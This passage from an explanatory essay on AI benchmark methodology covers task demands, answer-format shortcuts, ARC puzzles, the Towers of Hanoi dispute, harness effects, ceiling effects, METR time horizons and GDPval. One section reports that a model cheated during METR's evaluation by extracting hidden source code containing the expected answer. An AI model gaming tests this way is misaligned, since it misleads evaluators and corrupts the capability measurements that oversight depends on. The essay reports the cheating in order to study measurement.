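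Neuropsychologists look for a stronger pattern called a double dissociation. Suppose a patient with brain damage understands speech but can hardly speak. Speaking and understanding may depend on different parts of the brain, or speaking may just be harder and suffer first from any damage. A second patient who speaks fluently but understands little makes it unlikely that difficulty is the explanation, since speaking can't be both harder and easier than understanding. In the AI example, the equivalent result would be that longer passages lower scores on the reading questions but not on the sums, and bigger numbers do the reverse. That would show that the two tasks depend on partly different things, but it wouldn't identify those things.

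### Answer format and small models

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in AI. They tested 13 open base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions.

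Hu and Frank tested each model on four kinds of problem, each in two formats. One format made few demands beyond the ability of interest, and the other added another demand, such as understanding a question about language. They predicted that the extra demands would reduce small models' performance more than large models'.

| Problem | Format with fewer extra demands | Format with more | Does the gap shrink with size? |
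|---|---|---|---|
| Number patterns | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Write the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Trick questions | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | Write the answer | Not significantly |
| Last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability after the passage | Ask which word comes next | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct | Yes (p = 0.046) |

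Measuring these gaps in percentage points would be misleading. On the simple success curve, an extra demand of one unit lowers a score from 50% to 27%, but from 95% only to 88%. The gap would look smaller for strong models even if the extra demand were the same for every model. Hu and Frank avoided this by comparing log odds, which correspond to ability minus demand on that curve, or log probabilities for the last-word problems. They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On number patterns and last words, the ability appeared earlier in the easier format.

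Guessing is the best rival explanation for the first two rows. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must give the coat's price. A model that can't solve this will choose $1.50 over the tempting $3 about half the time, but will almost never write $1.50 unprompted. So weak models will show a large gap between choosing the answer and writing it, even if they have no hidden ability. Hu and Frank report that the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but preferred odd answers to both, which doesn't look much like hidden reasoning.

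The last two rows are better evidence. Guessing gives 50% in both grammar formats, since each offers two sentences, and the last-word test has no options to guess from. However, the grammar result is only just significant, and Pythia and OLMo models of all sizes scored little better than chance when asked directly.

Later work partly supports this. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) subtracts accuracy on questions about grammar from accuracy measured through probabilities. For the languages with the most training text, the difference shrinks from 0.473 in Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model to 0.070 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

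But asking a model questions can also work better than using its probabilities. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found this to be generally true for words such as "some", which often implies "not all". *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), which studied how emphasis changes the meaning of a sentence, found that probabilities still worked better for small models. For the larger Gemma 4 models, however, asking the model to choose between two sentences worked much better than comparing their probabilities. A sentence's probability also depends on how natural its style is, and the test sentences marked emphasis in an unnatural way, which matters less when the model only has to read them.

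So the format with fewer extra demands in 2024 may have more for another model or topic. Evaluators can't identify the less demanding format by picking the one with the higher score, because that would make the claim that extra demands lower scores true by definition. Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a task demand is informal. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* suggests that neither format has to be the true measure, and that the two may test different sides of language ability, like speaking and understanding.

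### Answers without questions

A multiple-choice format removes the demand of producing an answer, but the options may also contain clues. In 2024 Pacchiardi and colleagues reported that simple classifiers that used little more than the short word sequences in each item could get high scores on several benchmarks without having the abilities those benchmarks were meant to test.

A more direct experiment is to delete the question. A model that sees only the options cannot use the ability the question calls for, so it should score no better than chance. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tried this on MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each. Without the image or the question, accuracy was 51%, where guessing would give 10%. GPQA's creators had taken steps to prevent this, but on SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA that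 language models helped to write, accuracy was 34%, where guessing would again give 10%.

A model that can see the question may ignore the clues, so these figures don't mean that half of a normal MMMU Pro score comes from them. Some of the successes also require knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes infer the missing question and then answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with four options: a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three don't break down naturally, infer that the question is about recycling, and then pick the soda can.

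*BenchMarker* separates the two cases by asking three models to guess the missing question as well as the answer. If they choose the right option but their question differs in meaning from the real one, the item counts as having a shortcut. The rule is sensible, but it relies on another language model to compare the questions, and a model that guesses the question correctly may still have used a crude clue to choose the answer.

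Changing the clue is more conclusive. In one item from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, one option was a different kind of answer from the others. When the researchers made the options alike, models could no longer answer without seeing the question. An evaluator would measure how much a clue contributes to the normal score by keeping the question and changing only the options. McCoy and colleagues' test of BERT, described earlier, worked in a similar way.

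### The same puzzles as text and as images

In an ARC puzzle (from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. Models usually get the puzzles as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, while people see them as pictures.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models both versions of 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked the models for each puzzle's rule as well as the finished grid, and in some runs let them write and run Python code. The last column shows how often a model stated the rule the puzzle's creators intended.

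| Model | Text: right grid | Images: right grid | Images with Python: right grid | Images with Python: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People got 73.0% of the grids right when they saw the puzzles as images. If we judged by grid accuracy alone, we would conclude that o3 reasons slightly better than people when it gets the puzzles as text but hardly reasons at all when it gets them as images.

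The stated rules cast doubt on both conclusions. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so some of their errors came from seeing the puzzle or drawing the answer. For instance, they often got the size of the grid wrong. Python probably helped o3 by letting it use image-processing software to find the cells. In 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V* reported that GPT-4V, which could see images, did worse on ConceptARC than the text-only GPT-4, and took this as further evidence of a large gap in abstract reasoning. Beger and colleagues' results suggest that such a drop can come largely from problems with vision.

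When the puzzles were presented as text, some correct grids came from unintended rules. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fits the examples only because of the digits, which were supposed to be arbitrary labels. In the text runs with Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

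The comparison with people is less certain than it looks, because Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the figure for people would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The rule a model states may also differ from the one it used, although the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

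Switching from images to text therefore changes two things at once. It removes the need for vision, a demand that can hide an ability, and it adds numbers, whose order and size can give clues that let a model succeed without the ability. Beger and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the numbers in a small follow-up experiment by replacing each digit with a symbol such as & or # and changing nothing else. On the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (the original ARC), GPT-5.2 dropped from 77% to 63% in one pass and from 81% to 67% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it dropped from 23% to 17% and from 23% to 13%.

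Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the digits. But the symbols might have been harder for the model to read, in which case they added a demand instead of removing a clue. A control task could help, such as copying a grid or reporting the colour of a given cell. If GPT-5.2 does this as accurately with symbols as with digits, reading is probably not the problem. Either way, about 14 percentage points of the ARC-AGI-1 score depend on a choice of notation that should not matter.

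One right grid is also weak evidence that a model has found the rule. In a puzzle about picking the middle colour, Claude instead took the second smallest of the rarest values and happened to get the right answer. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) made lucky successes less likely by introducing 1,600 new text puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model on average, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

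That drop does not show how often the models had the wrong rule. Even for a model that knows the rule, occasional slips add up over ten grids, as with the bundles of sums earlier. Still, getting all ten right is much better evidence of an ability than getting one right, and asking the models to state the rule as well would help explain the failures.

### Long answers and impossible puzzles

Zhou and colleagues used their demand ratings to argue that length, more than reasoning, explains why models fail at large Towers of Hanoi puzzles. Experiments can test this more directly. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported the disputed results in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They changed the size of four puzzles and kept the rules fixed. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take at least 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

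Shojaee and colleagues gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini 25 attempts at each size. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limits. The researchers saw this as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning.

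*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied in the same month. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of it. One of his objections, about the River Crossing puzzle, is decisive. Pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. The models were marked as failing versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

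Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens or stopped early to avoid doing so. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not 13. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

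In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers above 12 discs and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most models fail well before they reach the output limit. Lawsen himself estimated that writing out the eight-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first error around move 40.

A constant error rate per move does not explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. If that means 95%, and every move is equally likely to go wrong, it should solve eight discs about 66% of the time, but almost none of the eight-disc solutions in its reasoning were correct. When Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 without the usual randomness in its choice of words, it failed at eight discs, which it had solved 18.2% of the time with that randomness.

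In their most informative experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the full solution procedure in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions. Shojaee and colleagues see this as further evidence of weak reasoning. It also suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out many exact steps rather than finding a plan.

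Lawsen asked models for a short program, which removes the need to carry out those steps, and the scores went up, which fits that explanation. But the program for the Towers of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have remembered it. The two experiments don't show whether the models chose wrong moves or lost track of where the discs were.

*LEAD* (2026) uses a design that could separate these. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model must write the resulting position after every move, so an evaluator can see which kind of error came first. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, which is as hard to choose as before but doesn't involve a long history.

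Part of the original finding still holds despite the dispute. Most of the models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves and is solvable by the condition given in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), so neither length nor impossibility explains that failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few such puzzles in training. These models from early 2025 also could not reliably carry out long exact procedures, which matters to anyone who needs such work done without tools. But the number of discs at which they failed the Towers of Hanoi is a poor measure of how much reasoning they could do, because adding discs makes the answer much longer and barely changes the reasoning behind each move.

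### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC series, consists of small games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, the benchmark's creators tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long.

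| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted pair, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the difference ranges from 36 to 81 percentage points. More computing doesn't explain this difference, since the adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. That would make sense if a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the game again at each turn, and extra effort helps it do so.

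OpenAI had given this explanation for an earlier model two months before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support this explanation. The published totals combine both changes, so they don't show how much each contributed.

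Whether the harness is a confound depends on what the score is supposed to show. The adapter score is better evidence for the claim that Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, because the Standard harness also requires Astra to decide what to write down. The adapter gives Astra only its own earlier work, with no solutions or outside tools. For a company that uses Astra in a product with these features, 99.9% is the more relevant figure because the company is buying the whole system.

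ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers because every model gets the same simple interface. It also believes a truly general system should solve the games under those conditions. The first reason is sound, but models depend on saved reasoning to different degrees, so the same interface does not place equal demands on them. ARC Prize now reports both scores, clearly labeled, which seems the best solution.

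Comparing scores from different harnesses is an error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the gain was 55 percentage points, not 92. That is still a very large improvement, and the harness can't explain it.

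### Matched conditions for people and machines

Comparisons with people raise the same problem, because people and machines rarely take a test under the same conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence from linguistics and developmental psychology. A difference in performance may reflect a difference in ability, or only a difference in the circumstances of the test. He proposed giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, or adapting the task so that it makes similar demands on both.

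Zhou and Firestone's 2019 study used the second approach. Certain images lead image-recognition systems to give labels that look absurd to people. But the systems have to choose from a fixed list of labels, a limit people don't normally face. The study showed people such images with possible labels and asked which one the machine had chosen. People did better than chance, which suggested that the machine's errors were less strange than they seemed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much people and machines agreed, although its reanalysis still found some agreement above chance.

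The ARC results need similar care. People in the ConceptARC study saw pictures and filled in grids with an editing tool, while the models that came close to them or beat them read and wrote digits. Nobody has tested whether people would also use numerical shortcuts if they had to read the digits. People playing ARC-AGI-3 remember what they were just thinking, but a model in the Standard harness can do so only if it writes its thoughts down. ARC Prize also tested Astra while letting it write and run its own programs. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize rightly treats that result as one for the model and its tools combined.

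People are also less reliable than these comparisons often assume. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which sounds like a statement about a typical person. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. (Psychological tests written for people raise further problems when AI takes them, which a later section covers.)

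An explanation that blames a model's failure on a specific demand, such as the format, the images, the length or the harness, can be tested. If it is right, the score should rise when the experimenter removes that demand, and the model should struggle with a control task that makes only that demand. If such explanations are thought of afterwards and left untested, it is fair to object that no result could ever count against the claim that a model has an ability.

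Some of this section's explanations for model failures have been tested this way. OpenAI's complaint about the harness held up when ARC Prize ran both versions. The claim that models failed the Towers of Hanoi because they reached their output limit mostly did not hold up, since they made errors long before the limit. Lawsen's other suggestion, that the models stopped listing moves even though they could have continued, still needs a proper test. An evaluator could ask for the 255 moves in batches of 20 and see whether the errors disappear.

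Evaluators can also decide in advance which causes of failure to discount. Harding and Sharadin let them restrict the test conditions to those of the intended use. If a firm receives its puzzles as scanned drawings and can't convert them to text, it has little reason to discount o3's score of 5.6% on puzzles in that form.

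## When a benchmark's difficulty range does not cover the systems tested

Removing a demand can't raise a model's score if it already gets every item right, and adding one can't lower the score if it gets every item wrong. Comparisons between systems have the same limit, so they need good difficulty coverage, meaning enough items at every level of difficulty at which the systems differ. If the items are too easy, strong systems all score near 100%, like the two hypothetical systems earlier that scored 98.2% and 99.8%. This is a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same problem near 0%, when the items are too hard. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%, so all the leading models were within about half a percentage point of each other.

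The percentage itself is steadier near the ends of a test. On 100 items, a system with a 50% chance of success on each has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 5 points, and a system with a 98% chance has one of only 1.4 points. But the success curve is so flat near the top that each point there corresponds to a much larger difference in ability. On the simple logistic curve, with n items of equal difficulty, the standard error of the ability estimate is:

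1/√(nP(1 − P))

With 100 items, this gives 0.2 units of ability when P is 50%, and 0.71 units when P is 98% or 2%. An evaluator would need almost 1,300 items at 98% to match the precision of 100 items at 50%. A perfect score is even less informative. If a system gets all 100 items right, its ability is probably at least 3.5 units above their demand level, but the score sets no upper limit.

In fourteen months, AI systems went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, to solving almost all of it. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

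The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer, the 2025 score on the others would have been only about 9%. Progress was clearly very large, but the tier can no longer measure how much better the next model is than Astra.

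### METR's time horizon

One response is to use a scale with no maximum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and others used this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to introduce the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

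*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains the appeal of measuring tasks by how long they take humans. No single existing test covers both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs in one go. Human completion time puts short and long tasks on the same scale, so an evaluator can compare models that need quite different test items.

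METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a logistic curve to the results, and finds the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

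The scale has no maximum, but the tasks only go up to a certain difficulty. The table gives estimates from the version of the suite that METR (2026) released in January. It also includes a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
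| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so the January figures are not exact. They still fit the pattern expected from a test with too few hard items. The estimates are most precise for models in the middle of the range, while for Opus 4.6 the upper bound of the estimate is more than twelve times the lower bound. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this uncertainty to the nearly saturated task suite and says it is now very hard to tell different levels of capability apart.

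Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The figure is good evidence that Mythos can do most of the suite's tasks, but weak evidence about how it would do on a 40-hour task.

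With so few long tasks, marking decisions also matter a great deal. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
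|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no results on several of the long tasks it most needed. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend, along with other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, so the time horizon contributed little to that judgement.

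METR published results from a newer suite in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These last two sources are press accounts, but they suggest that the longer tasks have raised the ceiling.

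The same update seems to have produced a floor effect. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. If METR counted only useful designs, every model would score zero, so the count could not show which model came closest or whether newer models had improved.

Extending a test can also change the scores of systems that have not changed. For the January version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Chance and new testing software contributed to these shifts, but METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Adding hard tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise, but readers can't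 safely compare a score from the old suite with one from the new.

### When the last unsolved items are faulty

Marking errors can also create a ceiling. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the marking rejects every correct answer to 50 of them. A system that solves 40% of the sound items fails 620 items, 8% of them faulty. A system that solves 98% of the sound items fails 69, 72% of them faulty. As systems improve, the items they still fail become less informative about ability.

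SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, appears to have reached this stage. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and reported that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so the remaining failures were a poor measure of unsolved difficulty.

OpenAI chose those 138 problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. The flawed tests also don't set a firm ceiling of 84%, because a model can pass one by happening to write the particular solution it accepts or by reproducing a solution memorized in training. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A rise of a few points near the top of this benchmark could therefore reflect better programming, lucky matches with the tests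 or better recall of the answers.

Moving to a harder benchmark does not necessarily help, because its items may be faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, to be broken. Errors are difficult to avoid in hard items because fewer people can check them, and when a system fails a faulty item, evaluators may assume the item is just hard. Evaluators can at least audit the items that strong systems fail. They should also audit a sample of the items those systems pass, or they will correct only the errors that lower scores and leave those that raise them.

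Broken items matter even more when measuring high reliability. If 2% of the items at every length are impossible to pass, no system can score 99% at any length, so every system's 99% time horizon would be zero. This is one reason METR reports horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

METR's scale assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This assumption works well over a wide range. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

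Within a narrow range, human time predicts a task's difficulty for a model much less well. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured everything that made a task hard for GPT-5, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. So a user can't tell from the horizon which two-hour tasks the model can do.

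Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Fithian instead used a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty, and it predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for the AI systems than a two-minute one.

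Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch may also help explain why GPT-4's interval in the table is so wide, because its estimate of 3.5 minutes falls there. Where difficulty hardly changes with human time, a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in minutes. Because the horizon is measured in human time, its steady doubling doesn't show that ability is growing at a steady rate.

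Human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, and used estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who might have finished if they had kept going. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

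The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense, because multiplying every human time by the same number changes all the horizons but not how fast they grow. The doubling time would change more if the error grew with task length. This could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, for example, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

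Measuring difficulty by human error rates instead of time has a similar problem. People's results would have put the ARC-AGI-3 games at the easy end, although leading models at first scored close to zero on them. An obscure question about medieval law would be at the hard end because hardly anyone knows the answer, but a language model may have read that answer many times.

An evaluator can rank items by how often existing AI systems fail them, but that ranking may not hold for a new system with different strengths. It also puts faulty items among the hardest, since every system fails them.

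### Better coverage and its costs

An adaptive test gives a harder item after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so it soon concentrates on items the system has about a 50% chance of getting right. By the formula above, eight such items are as informative as 100 items that the system has a 98% chance of getting right. This can save a lot of money when a single run takes hours. But the evaluator needs to know the items' difficulties in advance, and the method doesn't help if the suite has too few hard items. On METR's January suite, an adaptive test of Mythos would have quickly used up the five longest tasks.

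Evaluators can also record something that still varies after scores reach the maximum. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves later models almost no room to score higher, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players on average. If a later model used fewer still, the number of actions would distinguish the two models, though it may measure how efficiently they explore more than whether they can find the rules.

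The most obvious remedy is to write harder items, and the easiest way to make items harder is to make them longer. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,431 tasks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out requests. Its challenging set of 644 includes 354 tasks from different fields, such as a type of business or consumer app, each chosen because it needed the longest chain of tool calls in its field. A longer chain may require better planning, but it also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

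Most tasks also have a marking list, averaging about ten requirements, and the agent has to satisfy every one. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, completed 58.5% of the tasks, which Shen and colleagues present as a sign that the benchmark remains challenging. Scores do have plenty of room to rise, but some of that room may come from the number of requirements, as with the bundles of sums earlier.

The tasks also mix ten capabilities, including planning, tool use and data analysis. Shen and colleagues report a separate score for each capability, but they calculate it from all the tasks that involve it. If an agent fails a task because of poor planning, its scores for tool use and data analysis can drop too. Their count of error types in Claude Opus 4.7's runs is more helpful. Planning problems made up 36.7% of the errors, and direct mistakes in using tools were much less common.

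METR's long tasks resemble debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. In 2025, METR observed that agents seemed to have more trouble carrying out a sequence of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. A longer time horizon may therefore reflect fewer mistakes, better recovery from mistakes or better programming. To find out whether models have become better programmers, a researcher would also need short tasks that require harder programming.

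## Whether the mix of test tasks matches real work

An insurer that wants a model to answer customers' letters can test it on past letters without a theory of abilities. It picks 400 of them at random, has the model answer them and asks its own staff to mark the answers. If 80% are acceptable, the model should answer about 80% of future letters acceptably, give or take 4 percentage points for chance. The letters require different mixtures of reading, arithmetic and tact, and a random sample includes each kind of letter roughly as often as customers send it.

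The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued for this kind of sampling in the 1940s and 1950s, most fully in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). He thought psychologists should sample situations as well as people. They tested many people because one person's results are weak evidence about people in general, but they often tested all of them in one artificial situation and then generalised to every other situation. In his 1944 study of how people judge size, the experimenter interrupted the participant's ordinary life from time to time to ask about the size of whatever was in view.

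Brunswik also objected to experiments that vary one factor and hold the rest fixed. In ordinary life, an object's distance, brightness and apparent size tend to change together, and people rely on those connections. An experiment that breaks them may test something people never have to do. The same objection applies to giving a model sums without the passages around them, because few customers send sums that way, although the results do help explain the model's failures.

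### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to copy the mix of professional work in the US economy. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its duties as digital, with frequent and important duties weighted more heavily. The duties came from O*NET, the US labour department's database of occupations. This produced 44 occupations, from compliance officers to film editors.

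Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and a professional's finished work. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's work with the human's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed about 71% of the time.

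When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

Later results are harder to compare with these. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since used an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a gain of 6.2 points over the previous Astra, but gives no absolute score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, but its scale ranks models against one another and has no human baseline.

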